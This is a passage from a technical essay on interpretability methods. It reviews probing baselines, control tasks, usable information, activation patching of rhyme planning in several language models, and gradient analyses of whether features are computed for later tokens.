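Garg recomputed several well-known probing results this way. None concerns later tokens, but they show how much a floor can matter. In one, probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only n-grams from the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents them.

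Another case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of a board game in which discs change colour. A linear probe classified 74% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. Assuming that every disc keeps the colour it was placed with gets 80%, which is the floor. The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 1 and $U = (0.74 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = -0.3$. The probe failed because its labels did not match the form in which the hidden states carry the information. When researchers labelled the squares "mine", "theirs" or "empty" instead, a linear probe got 99%, against a floor of 81%.

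The baseline depends on how well the text-only classifier can use the context. If the classifier is too weak to learn rhymes, the baseline will be too low, and a probe that reads a copied "fright" from the hidden state will look better than it should.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the probe to predict these labels from the same hidden states. Because the labels are random, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

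The main example is labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using states from ELMo, an older language model without attention. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network predicts parts of speech from ELMo's states with 97.3% accuracy, but it also reaches 92.8% on meaningless labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is just $97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$ points. Its high part-of-speech accuracy could therefore come from information in ELMo's states or from the probe's ability to memorise. ELMo may still have contributed more than 4.5 points, because a probe that can memorise may not have done so on the real task. The linear probe is only 0.1 points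 less accurate on parts of speech and far worse at memorising, so its score is better evidence that the states encode them. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, barely changed the larger network's selectivity.

One could adapt the control to lookahead by assigning each current token a random "later token" and training the probe to predict it. A probe that does this well could also learn a bigram table from the states. The linear map to the vocabulary in *Future Lens* is large enough to make this a realistic concern. The control reuses the saved states, so it needs no further runs of the language model.

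Hewitt and Liang intended success on random labels to depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. In its experiments, accuracy on these labels dropped substantially when the states came from a random model, so this accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the states. Low selectivity may therefore mean either that the probe is too powerful or that the states preserve the input unusually well.

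### Untrained networks and shuffled text

A network with random weights can still preserve information about its input, so a probe on an untrained network shows how much can be predicted from the input and the architecture alone. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. Probes on ELMo's two trained layers reached 97.2% and 96.6%, so training those layers added at most 0.9 percentage points.

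Selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words. The layer may therefore have learned more about parts of speech than "almost nothing". Adding an untrained network as a control for Ma and Rui's couplets would double the number of runs, and it couldn't rule out that training only taught the model to copy earlier words more cleanly.

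Training a second model on shuffled text gives a closer comparison, because that model learns something about the data but not its order. In 2026, a researcher posted experiments of this kind to an online forum, covering seven kinds of sequence, among them Othello games, Bach's music, city routes and aircraft flights. They trained small transformers, with 0.27 to 13 million parameters, on three versions of the data:

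- the real sequences
- sequences with their own tokens in random order, which preserves what occurs together
- sequences shuffled across the whole dataset, which preserves only overall frequencies

In the flight data, the researcher transplanted hidden states to test whether they carried the phase of flight (climb, cruise or descent). The effect was 0.47 with real sequences, 0.31 with sequences shuffled within each flight and zero with sequences shuffled across flights. Roughly two-thirds of the effect therefore didn't depend on the order within a flight.

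For city routes, probes beat an untrained network by 0.51 to 0.55 at identifying the part of the city. Shuffling across the dataset reduced this advantage to 0.01. Most of the corresponding transplant effect, 0.74 out of 0.94, was already present in the token vectors before the first layer. The model had learned which places occur together and needed little further computation to locate them.

The researcher hypothesized that a hidden state contains a feature if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. To test this, they published predictions before training the models, then measured the gap between trained and untrained networks.

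In the first test, a model had to write a path through a maze. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so a probe should not have been able to read the starting cell late in the path. The researcher predicted that the probe would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. It scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.15, so the prediction failed.

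They then weakened the hypothesis to allow for attention copying early tokens forward whether or not they are useful. The second test used web server request logs. As predicted, the size of a session's first response was readable, with a gap of 0.17. The running count of large responses was predicted not to be readable, because it is not a token that attention can copy. This prediction failed too, with a gap of 0.29. A probe could estimate the count from position alone, since it tends to rise through a session, but the gap was still 0.22 after correcting for position.

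The maze result matters for lookahead because a probe for later tokens could use a copied token that the next prediction doesn't need. It's less clear that either feature was useless to the model. A session that has had many large responses will probably have more, so the count may well help predict the next token even if it isn't strictly necessary. The models were also tiny, and the researcher hadn't checked whether they produced valid next steps in these two domains.

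The shuffled-text control takes far more compute than the others because it requires training another model. For GPT-2, that would use as much compute as one of Wu and colleagues' training runs.

### Other positions and unseen words

Comparing probes at different positions takes no extra runs. In a couplet, every position in the second line can attend to "fright". If hidden states only accumulated earlier text, probes at those positions should predict the rhyme about as well as a probe at the newline. Ma and Rui found that probes at the last word of the first line and at the newline predicted it substantially better than probes at later positions. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the newline's advantage was clearly above zero only in the largest model of each.

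This is evidence against passive accumulation, but the newline state might just summarise the line that has ended. Comparing two newlines helps separate these possibilities. Maar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a few active features, on Gemma2 9B. One feature was active on "-ight" words and on the newline after a first line ending in one. In a sample of 100 couplets, it was systematically inactive on the newline after the second line, which also ends in an "-ight" word but doesn't need a rhyme to follow. If the model copied the last word's sound into every newline, the feature should have been active at both. Maar and colleagues call such observations suggestive, which seems right for a single feature.

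As a control, *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* compares the state just before "a" or "an" with states before randomly chosen tokens in similar contexts. In late layers, the probe predicted the token after next much better before an article, so its accuracy varies by position. However, the word after the article may be unusually easy to guess from these texts, and this control doesn't correct for that.

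A probe can score well by memorising the label of each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve Hewitt and Liang's control task with no learned parameters. The table returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. If 5% of test words are new and the most common label is right for 20% of those, the table scores $1 - 0.05 \times 0.80 = 96\%$. Keeping every test word out of the training set prevents this. A rhyme probe would then train on lines ending in "light" and "sight" and be tested on lines ending in "fright".

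Holding out the whole "-ight" family is a stricter test, but it wouldn't work with Ma and Rui's type of probe, which needs training examples for each word it predicts. A linear map to a later state, as in *Future Lens*, could still predict "night" without them. These splits take no more compute but leave fewer training examples.

Garg trained a text-only baseline on two datasets of statements comparing numbers. It predicted whether a statement was true with accuracy 0.97 to 0.99, so probes could hardly do better on those datasets. When Garg tested the same baseline on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, about chance. Published probes got 0.97 on the same transfer, so the wording of the training statements can't explain their success.

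### Information left once the text is accounted for

These controls all try to isolate the information about a later token that remains in the state once the visible text is accounted for. In the usual sense of information, due to Claude Shannon, there is never any left. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let $X$ be the text up to position $i$, $h$ the hidden state there and $Y$ a later token. The model computes $h$ from $X$ alone, so

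$$I(h; Y) \le I(X; Y) \quad\text{and}\quad I(h; Y \mid X) = 0.$$

The first statement follows from the data processing inequality. The second holds because anyone who has the text could run the model to get $h$, so $h$ adds no information. Both statements assume a reader with unlimited computing power.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption. Their example is an intercepted message in code. It contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no Shannon information but makes the plans usable.

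They define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the average surprisal of the best permitted reader $f$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right].$$

Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader gets $X$, compared with getting no input:

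$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information.

For lookahead, the reader should have the text in both cases. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the definition to a baseline $B$, which here is some representation of the visible text:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h).$$

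To estimate how much the hidden state adds beyond the baseline, researchers train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. Both probes use the same saved states, so the language model doesn't have to run again.

In an invented language, each text starts with two letters, each A or B at random, and ends with S if they match and D if they don't. A linear probe that gets only the two letters can't predict the ending, because whether they match isn't a linear function of the letters. If the model has computed whether they match and stored the answer in its hidden state $h$, a linear probe on $h$ predicts the ending perfectly. Given the letters, $h$ adds no Shannon information about the ending, but it adds one bit of information that a linear probe can use.

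The measure also handles copying correctly. In the first version of the four-token language, the state at the dash holds a copy of the first letter, which is also the last letter. The copy adds nothing if $B$ includes the first letter, but it adds one bit if $B$ contains only the dash, so a researcher has to say what the baseline includes. The choice of readers also matters, because the measure would be zero again if the set included the language model itself.

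Conditional probing is better than training one probe on the text, another on the state alone, and subtracting. If a state contains only what the text doesn't make obvious, a probe on that state could score below the text baseline even though the state adds something useful. For coarse parts of speech in ELMo, separate probes found 0.20 bits more in the first layer than in the word vectors, and 0.16 bits more in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of what the second layer seemed to lack was information that the word vectors already supplied.

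### Measuring the planning horizon with discrete codes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, use Shannon's mutual information instead of probes trained on later tokens. Mutual information is hard to estimate between vectors with thousands of entries, so they first compress the hidden states into a small number of codes.

One autoencoder compresses the hidden states from every position of the prompt and every layer except the last, an average of 135,168 numbers in the grammar task. It maps them to a single vector, replaces that vector with the nearest of 256 learned vectors, and tries to reconstruct the original states from the replacement. The code is the replacement vector's number. A second autoencoder compresses a later position's final-layer state to one of 64 codes. Neither autoencoder trains on the states the other compresses.

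Over many texts, they count how often each prompt code $a$ occurs with each later code $b$, and compute

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

They divide each result by the largest result across the distances they compare, so the numbers show only how the dependence changes with distance. In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, estimates from the codes ranked the cases correctly at every codebook size tested, and larger codebooks brought the estimates closer to the true values.

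They applied this to transformers the size of GPT-3 Small, trained separately on each task. In the grammar task, the model continues strings of symbols generated by fixed rules. The dependence was strongest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. A larger model with over 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decay.

In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order, and the model has to write a route from node 1 to node 2. The route has two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long version. In the short version, the prompt code was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first, so the dependence didn't decay steadily. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, and they conclude that the planning horizon depends on the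 task. They found no consistent difference when they trained models to predict several tokens at once.

A simpler explanation for the second node's advantage is that it may be easier to predict from a quick look at the text, whatever the model has planned. In the short version, only two connections in the prompt involve the goal, one for each correct route, so finding them narrows the second node to two candidates. The start has at least four connections, because two false routes also begin there.

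They also compared the correct route that the model didn't write with a false route. Among problems the model solved, the prompt code shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the false one in the short version, and 1.45 times as much in the long version. Both routes are in the prompt, so copying alone shouldn't favour either. The model seems to have computed something about which routes reach the goal, though detecting which nodes are next to the goal could account for part of the difference.

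Counting pairs of codes tends to overstate mutual information, because unrelated codes coincide by chance in a finite sample. The paper's appendix describes this bias as an underestimate. The error matters little with large samples. With 256 codes on one side, 64 on the other and a million texts, the bias would be about 0.01 bits by the standard approximation.

When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried probes on the grammar task, the probes clearly beat random guessing only for the first generated token. They argue that probe scores can mislead because the scores depend on how much the target varies. For example, a constant target is trivial to predict even though nothing carries information about it. This is a good objection to raw scores, but usable information is zero in this case because the target can be predicted without any input. They also show that rescaling a numerical target changes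 its usable information when the measure uses squared error. This problem doesn't arise when predicting tokens, which have no scale.

Their own measure has no text-only baseline. The prompt code summarises states computed from the prompt, so it can't contain more Shannon information about the later states than the prompt does. A rapid decay may mean that the grammar leaves distant symbols uncertain, and a slow decay may mean that the graph largely determines the route. Applying the same compression to the prompt's tokens would show how much of each pattern comes from the text alone.

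## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe on the newline state could pass all of these controls and still pick up something the model never uses. Checking this requires both probing and patching the same states. Ma and Rui ran linear probes and activation patching on couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted the coming rhyme from the newline state in several models, but only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme when they replaced that state.

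### Probing the newline

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the 1,200 couplets. Ma and Rui removed the second line of each, had the model under study write a replacement by always choosing the most probable token, and saved its hidden states. They used 1,000 of the couplets to train a separate probe for each layer and position to predict the rhyming word that the model had written. In one of their scores, a prediction is correct if that word is among the probe's top five guesses.

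As a control, they did the same with 1,200 passages of ordinary text from the Pile. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a unigram baseline at any layer. The rhyming word is also about eight tokens past the newline, yet the couplet probes predicted it far better.

Ma and Rui infer that models build these representations selectively, when a task calls for them. The comparison doesn't quite support this. The first line of a couplet narrows the rhyming word to a small set of candidates, while ordinary text allows many possibilities for the eighth token ahead. A probe that read a passive summary of the text would show the same difference. The control does show that probes of this kind can't predict distant tokens in every kind of text.

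Comparing positions within a couplet gives better evidence. For each model, the comparison uses the layer where the newline probe had its largest lead over a probe at the next position, where the second line begins. In Gemma-3 this lead grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the lead was clear only in the largest models.

Choosing the best layer inflates these numbers, since the largest of several dozen noisy differences will usually be positive even if the true gaps are all zero. With 200 test couplets, a single gap is uncertain by up to about 0.1 in either direction. The 0.11 gap could therefore be mostly luck, but the 0.38 gap is too large for that.

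### Patching the newline

For the patching, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line: "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", and "fright" and "fear". The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a patch should transfer little besides the sound. Each prompt includes the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a newline patch can't redirect the rhyme by changing the word right after the line break.

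They patched one layer at a time, at the last word or at the newline, and sampled 20 continuations per pair. The score is the share of continuations that rhyme with the corrupt prompt's word. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so this takes 620 patches and 12,400 continuations.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word redirected the rhyme well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the newline became effective around the same layer and peaked at 0.63 at layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word redirected the rhyme at a uniformly high rate, and patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer.

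A patch at one layer can fail because attention brings the original rhyme back into the newline state at a later layer, so Ma and Rui also replaced a position's states at every layer at once. The table shows the percentage of 100 continuations that used the corrupt prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
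| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Gemma-3-12B is the clearest case of probe and patch results disagreeing. Its newline probe has a positive gap, but patching the newline changed none of the 100 continuations to the new rhyme, even though patching the last word readily changes the rhyme. The three 7% results for Qwen3 are harder to interpret. Their intervals run from 3% to 14%, although Ma and Rui write that every interval except Gemma-3-27B's overlaps zero. The table has no rate for unpatched runs, so the 7% may just be how often these models produce the other rhyme by chance.

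Two further checks support the main result. Patching in a vector of zeros, or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme at the last word, so disturbing the state isn't enough to produce it. Steering vectors also matched the patching results. At the newline, they redirected 85% to 95% of Gemma-3-27B's lines when applied in layers 30 to 40, but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

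The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Ma and Rui computed their intervals by resampling the five prompt pairs, because the 20 continuations of one pair aren't independent evidence about couplets in general. The 95% interval for the 0.63 is 0.48 to 0.78, and individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. The 0.63 is probably a little too high because it comes from layer 33, the best of 62 layers.

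Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B, of the 14 models they tested, uses the newline. Maar and colleagues could also steer rhymes at the newline in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone therefore doesn't explain which models use the newline, since a 9-billion-parameter model does and a 70-billion-parameter one apparently doesn't.

### Five attention heads at layers 28 and 30

The crossover around layer 30 would make sense if attention heads near that depth copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Patching the last word below those heads changes what they copy, but patching it above them is too late because the newline already has the old rhyme. A patch at the newline works only above the heads, since they would copy the old rhyme back over an earlier one. This account also requires later positions to get the rhyme mainly from the newline. If they kept getting it from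 the last word in the upper layers, patching the last word in those layers would still work, as it does in Qwen3-32B.

Ma and Rui searched layers 27 to 45 for the heads. Replacing the output of any single head at the newline had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how much attention the newline pays to the last word. In three heads, the last word received between 95% and 99% of the attention. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of continuations. Replacing more heads, up to ten, did not increase that share.

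A stricter method, two-stage path patching, isolates the route from the last word through the heads to the newline:

1. Run the clean prompt with only the last word's state replaced, and record what each head writes at the newline.
2. Run the clean prompt again without that replacement, and insert only the recorded outputs of the chosen heads.

Doing this with the same five heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, redirected 57% of continuations, which is 90% of the 63% redirected by replacing the whole newline state at layer 33. Neither random sets of heads nor a control set chosen using the comma redirected any continuations. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline also had no effect.

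The 90% is a ratio of two rates from the same five prompt pairs, and its interval extends above 100%. Five was also the best-performing number of heads, and the rate fell to 32% with fifteen. There is good evidence that a handful of heads does most of the copying, but not that these exact five are needed.

### Searching for plans feature by feature

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a stricter test than a change of rhyme. It works with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Let $y_n$ be the token the model is about to write and $y_m$ a later one. A feature $f$ at layer $\ell$ and an earlier position $t$ counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria:

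- Future-token encoding: when the model's output layer decodes the feature's direction $W_\ell[f]$, $y_m$ is among the top $K$ tokens.
- Precursor influence: subtracting $\alpha W_\ell[f]$ from the hidden state, for some $\alpha > 0$, and regenerating the text changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

If a feature promotes $y_m$ but affects it only immediately before the model writes it, the label is "improvisation". If the feature promotes no later token, the label is "neither". The fourth label, "can't say", is for cases where $y_m$ was already in the prompt or the intervention produced gibberish.

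Testing every feature at every layer and position would take $26 \times 16{,}384 \times 100$, or about 43 million, tests for a 100-token prompt. (The paper gives about a tenth of this, apparently a slip.) The researchers reduce the number in stages:

1. They use gradients to find the 20,000 to 30,000 features that account for most of the model's prediction of $y_n$.
2. They keep those that promote some later token, and group the ones at the same layer and position that promote the same token, about 50 to a group.
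3. They subtract each group as a whole at several strengths and check for precursor influence.
4. Within the groups that pass, they search backwards for the earliest feature that still matters.
5. They test the remaining features just before $y_m$, to identify improvisation.

The experiments took 250 GPU-hours, 240 of them on the interventions, even though the autoencoders already existed.

For verse, the researchers tested Gemma on the couplet from the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. Gemma followed the line ending in "grab it" with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria at any point in the line. Some features responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", but those that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step. The researchers' working hypothesis is that Gemma improvises this rhyme.

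For code, the researchers applied the procedure to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma solves. It labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. One of the 13 asks for a list of pairs sorted by their second element. The model writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the "1" selects the second element. At the word "sorted", a feature already promotes "1". When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model closed the bracket straight after "marks", so the code sorted by the wrong element. They interpret this to mean that the model writes the comma because it is going to write the "1".

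Another example raises doubts about the criteria. The model writes $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$ to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, and the researchers trace the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But attention is causal and "find" comes before "tetrahedral", so the state at "find" can't contain a plan for this formula. Evidently, subtracting a large multiple of a direction can change the later text in all the required ways without removing a plan. The researchers also mention that some features meet both criteria although most of the tokens they promote are unrelated to the task.

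The base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, which was a wrong continuation. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right formula. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that is already there. However, the planning tasks may just have been harder, and the comparison is based on only six failures.

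### A plan, or a memory of the rhyme word?

Three studies reach different conclusions about whether the Qwen3 models plan rhymes. According to Ma and Rui, these models keep using the last word of the first line and form no planning site at the newline. Maar and colleagues classify them as planning. Hanna and Ameisen find that the larger ones plan the rhyme but don't choose the earlier words to fit it. The three studies largely agree that changing the hidden state at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, but they interpret this effect differently.

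The case for calling it memory starts from how easily a model can pass a patching test at the last word. Ma and Rui print one successful example for each prompt pair, and four of the five come from layers 0 to 2, where the state is still close to the token itself. Patching there is little different from editing the prompt, so a model that attends to the first line only when producing its final word would also pass. Hanna and Ameisen's circuits fit this description, because in Qwen-3 information about the rhyme reaches the second line only when the line is about to end. Even in Gemma2 9B, the two heads that Maar and colleagues identified contribute much only at certain positions, usually late in the second line.

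The best counterargument is that it shouldn't matter where a model stores the rhyme. Every position in the second line can attend directly to "fright", so a model that plans doesn't need a second copy at the newline. The important question is whether the rhyme influences the words before it, and Maar and colleagues have evidence that it does. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and those new words made the target rhyme more likely even after they removed the first line. This wouldn't happen if the model attended to "fright" only when producing the final word.

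This second argument uses the better criterion, but an effect at the newline still doesn't prove that the model has a plan, because the heads in Gemma-3-27B may only be copying the sound of "fright" to a second position. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their patches don't show whether the earlier words changed to suit it. Maar and colleagues provide that evidence for Gemma-3-27B, where steering at the newline gave regeneration scores comparable to steering at the last word. In the other models, the evidence for planned wording is weaker than it looks, since "-ight" lines may differ from "-ing" lines in subject as well as sound.

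An experiment on timing could separate the two readings by letting the first five words of the second line attend only to the "fear" version of the first line's end, and the remaining words only to the "fright" version. If the model waits until the end of the second line to look up the rhyme, it should rhyme with "fright" as often and as naturally as usual. If it plans, the first five words will lead towards "-ear", so the "-ight" rhyme should appear less often or fit less well. Because "fright" and "fear" mean nearly the same thing, a difference would be hard to attribute to the subject. None of these studies reports such a test. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the end of the first line throughout the second line, which prevents both a late lookup and an early plan.

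It would also help to know whether the state determines a particular word. A memory of "fright" contains the sound "-ight" but not a choice between "night" and "light". The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are harder to explain as memory than the sounds the open models seem to anticipate, because "rabbit" was not in the prompt.

### What a null result leaves open

Thirteen of the 14 models in Ma and Rui's table show little or no effect from patching at the newline. For some of them, this is very weak evidence that they have no plan there. Qwen3 0.6B took the new rhyme only 1% of the time even when the patch was at the last word, so patching at the newline would hardly have changed its rhymes even if it had a plan there.

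Five prompt pairs are also too few for a measured rate of zero to rule out a substantial true rate. For Gemma-3-4B and 12B, Ma and Rui report a peak newline rate of zero with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, but resampling five zeros always gives zero. If the model uses the newline in some couplets and not others, the true share could still be as high as 45%, because at that share five randomly chosen couplets would all show no use about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$).

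*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a null result with a much tighter bound for Gemma 2 2B. The prompts are the first three lines of a four-line poem, in matched versions that differ only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced the newline state after that line at every layer and had the model write the fourth. Out of 1,260 lines, 11 used the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%, but it used only seven combinations of prompts, so it too gives little evidence about how couplets vary.

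The newline states differed between the two versions, so they carried some information about the last word. The patch did not affect the rhyme, but 33 lines opened with the donor poem's last word, compared with 4 without the patch. When Jacopin instead steered the newline towards "around", the model began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases, but the effect was gone by the end of the line. These results show that the interventions reached the model, which is usually in doubt when an intervention fails.

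A null result can also look like a success. With steering, 38 lines ended in the target rhyme, compared with 21 without steering. But a line that begins with "around" may repeat the word at the end. When Jacopin counted only lines that didn't contain "around", none ended in the target rhyme with steering, compared with 17 without steering. Jacopin concludes that the tests did "not recover" a plan at the newline, and distinguishes this from refuting one.

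Even a large and careful null result of this kind doesn't rule out that the model keeps the rhyme in several places. Ma and Rui's search for heads shows how this can hide an effect. When they replaced the output of any one of the five heads, that head seemed to do nothing, because the other four still wrote the old rhyme into the newline state.

The same can happen with positions. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the newline, Gemma-3-27B could use the last word instead. Another model might use the last word by default and the newline only as a backup. Patching the newline would then change nothing, even though the model could use the copy there.

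Two tests could detect a backup. The first blocks attention from the second line to the last word and then patches the newline. If the rhyme then changes to match the patch, the model can use the newline copy, though it may never rely on it in ordinary runs. The second patches the last word while holding the newline at its original values. An ordinary patch at the last word also changes the newline, because the newline attends to the last word and picks up the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B, the ordinary patch redirected 76% of continuations. If that figure fell substantially with the newline held fixed, the newline would be contributing to the rhyme, despite its 1% in the table.

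## Was the information computed for the sake of later tokens?

Ma and Rui's patches are good evidence that Gemma-3-27B uses its newline state to choose the rhyme, but they don't show why that state carries the rhyme. The purpose claim is that training put it there because it helps at later positions. Testing this requires examining training itself or its traces in the finished model. Rofin and colleagues do both, asking whether the weights came to compute a given feature because of errors in predicting the next token or later ones.

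They are mainly interested in features that seem to have no immediate use. They define a feature as useless for the next token if an optimal next-token predictor could do without it. The stored sines in Wu and colleagues' numerical task are useless in this sense at the position where the model computes them.

### Splitting the gradient around one state

Wu and colleagues sorted the training gradient by pairs of positions. Rofin and colleagues instead pick one hidden state $h$, at position $i$ and some layer, and sort the gradient by whether it passes through $h$ on its way back to the weights. Let $\ell_j$ be the error of the prediction made at position $j$. Let $\bar\ell_j$ be the same error with $h$ detached, so that the backward pass treats $h$ as a constant. Then

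$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\left(\ell_i - \bar\ell_i\right)}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \nabla_\theta\left(\ell_j - \bar\ell_j\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla_\theta\, \bar\ell_j}_{\text{shared}} .$$

The barred terms cancel, so the three parts add up to the whole gradient. Errors before position $i$ don't depend on $h$, so they appear only in the shared part. The direct part comes from the next-token prediction at position $i$, and the pre-cached part from later predictions that depend on $h$ through attention.

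The shared part can produce a feature at a position where it has no use. In the four-token language with two dashes, the model predicts the last letter from position 3, so training improves a head that copies the first letter there. Position 2 also holds a dash, and nothing prevents the head from copying the letter there too, even though the letter is neither useful at that position nor stored for later. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

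The shared part includes some of the gradient that trains the computation at position $i$ to help later predictions. A later position may attend to position $i$ at a layer below $h$, and the gradient along that route counts as shared because it bypasses $h$. A large shared part therefore does not prove that a feature is there by accident.

### Measuring what each part contributed

To find out which part produced a feature, Rofin and colleagues compare the model during training with the finished model. A probe on the finished model supplies a direction $w$ for the feature. The mismatch between the current weights $\theta$ and the final weights $\theta^*$ on a given text is

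$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot h_\theta - w \cdot h_{\theta^*}\right)^2,$$

and the influence of a part $G$ of the gradient is

$$I(G) = \nabla_\theta R \cdot G .$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means a small step based on $G$ alone would bring the feature closer to its final form.

For example, suppose the feature has the value 3 in the finished model and 1 at an early checkpoint, so the mismatch (half the squared difference) is 2. If a step based on the direct part raises the value to 1.2, the mismatch falls to 1.62, and the direct influence is positive. If a step based on the pre-cached part lowers the value to 0.9, the mismatch rises to about 2.2, and the pre-cached influence is negative. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the sum of the influences over training, multiplied by the step size, roughly equals the mismatch at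 the start. Rofin and colleagues adapt the calculation to Adam, the optimiser they use, by keeping a separate running average of each part.

The probe's direction is known only after training ends, so each model is trained twice, the second time from the same initial weights and with the same data in the same order. This is practical only for small models.

### Two majority tasks

Rofin and colleagues first tried the method on two tasks where they knew what the model had to compute. In Majority, each text has ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from whichever were most frequent in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first.

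Conditioned Majority requires a head in the first layer to record at each position whether the preceding token was "A", and a head in the second layer to find the positions where it was. During the random tokens, this record doesn't help predict the next token.

Myopic training removed the pre-cached part, and using one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest limited sharing. Probes for the useless features did worst with both changes, and undoing either one improved their results. On Majority, all the models had at least 96% accuracy on the first token of the second half. On Conditioned Majority, ordinary models got 99% or more, while myopic models got 76% whether or not the two halves shared weights.

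In Majority, the running count of the most frequent token got most of its influence from the shared part during the random stretch, but this changed at the tenth token, where the count becomes useful for the next prediction. In Conditioned Majority with separate weights, the record of "A" came from the pre-cached part, as expected. With the usual shared weights there was no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect the model had found a shortcut.

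### Othello discs that don't affect the next move

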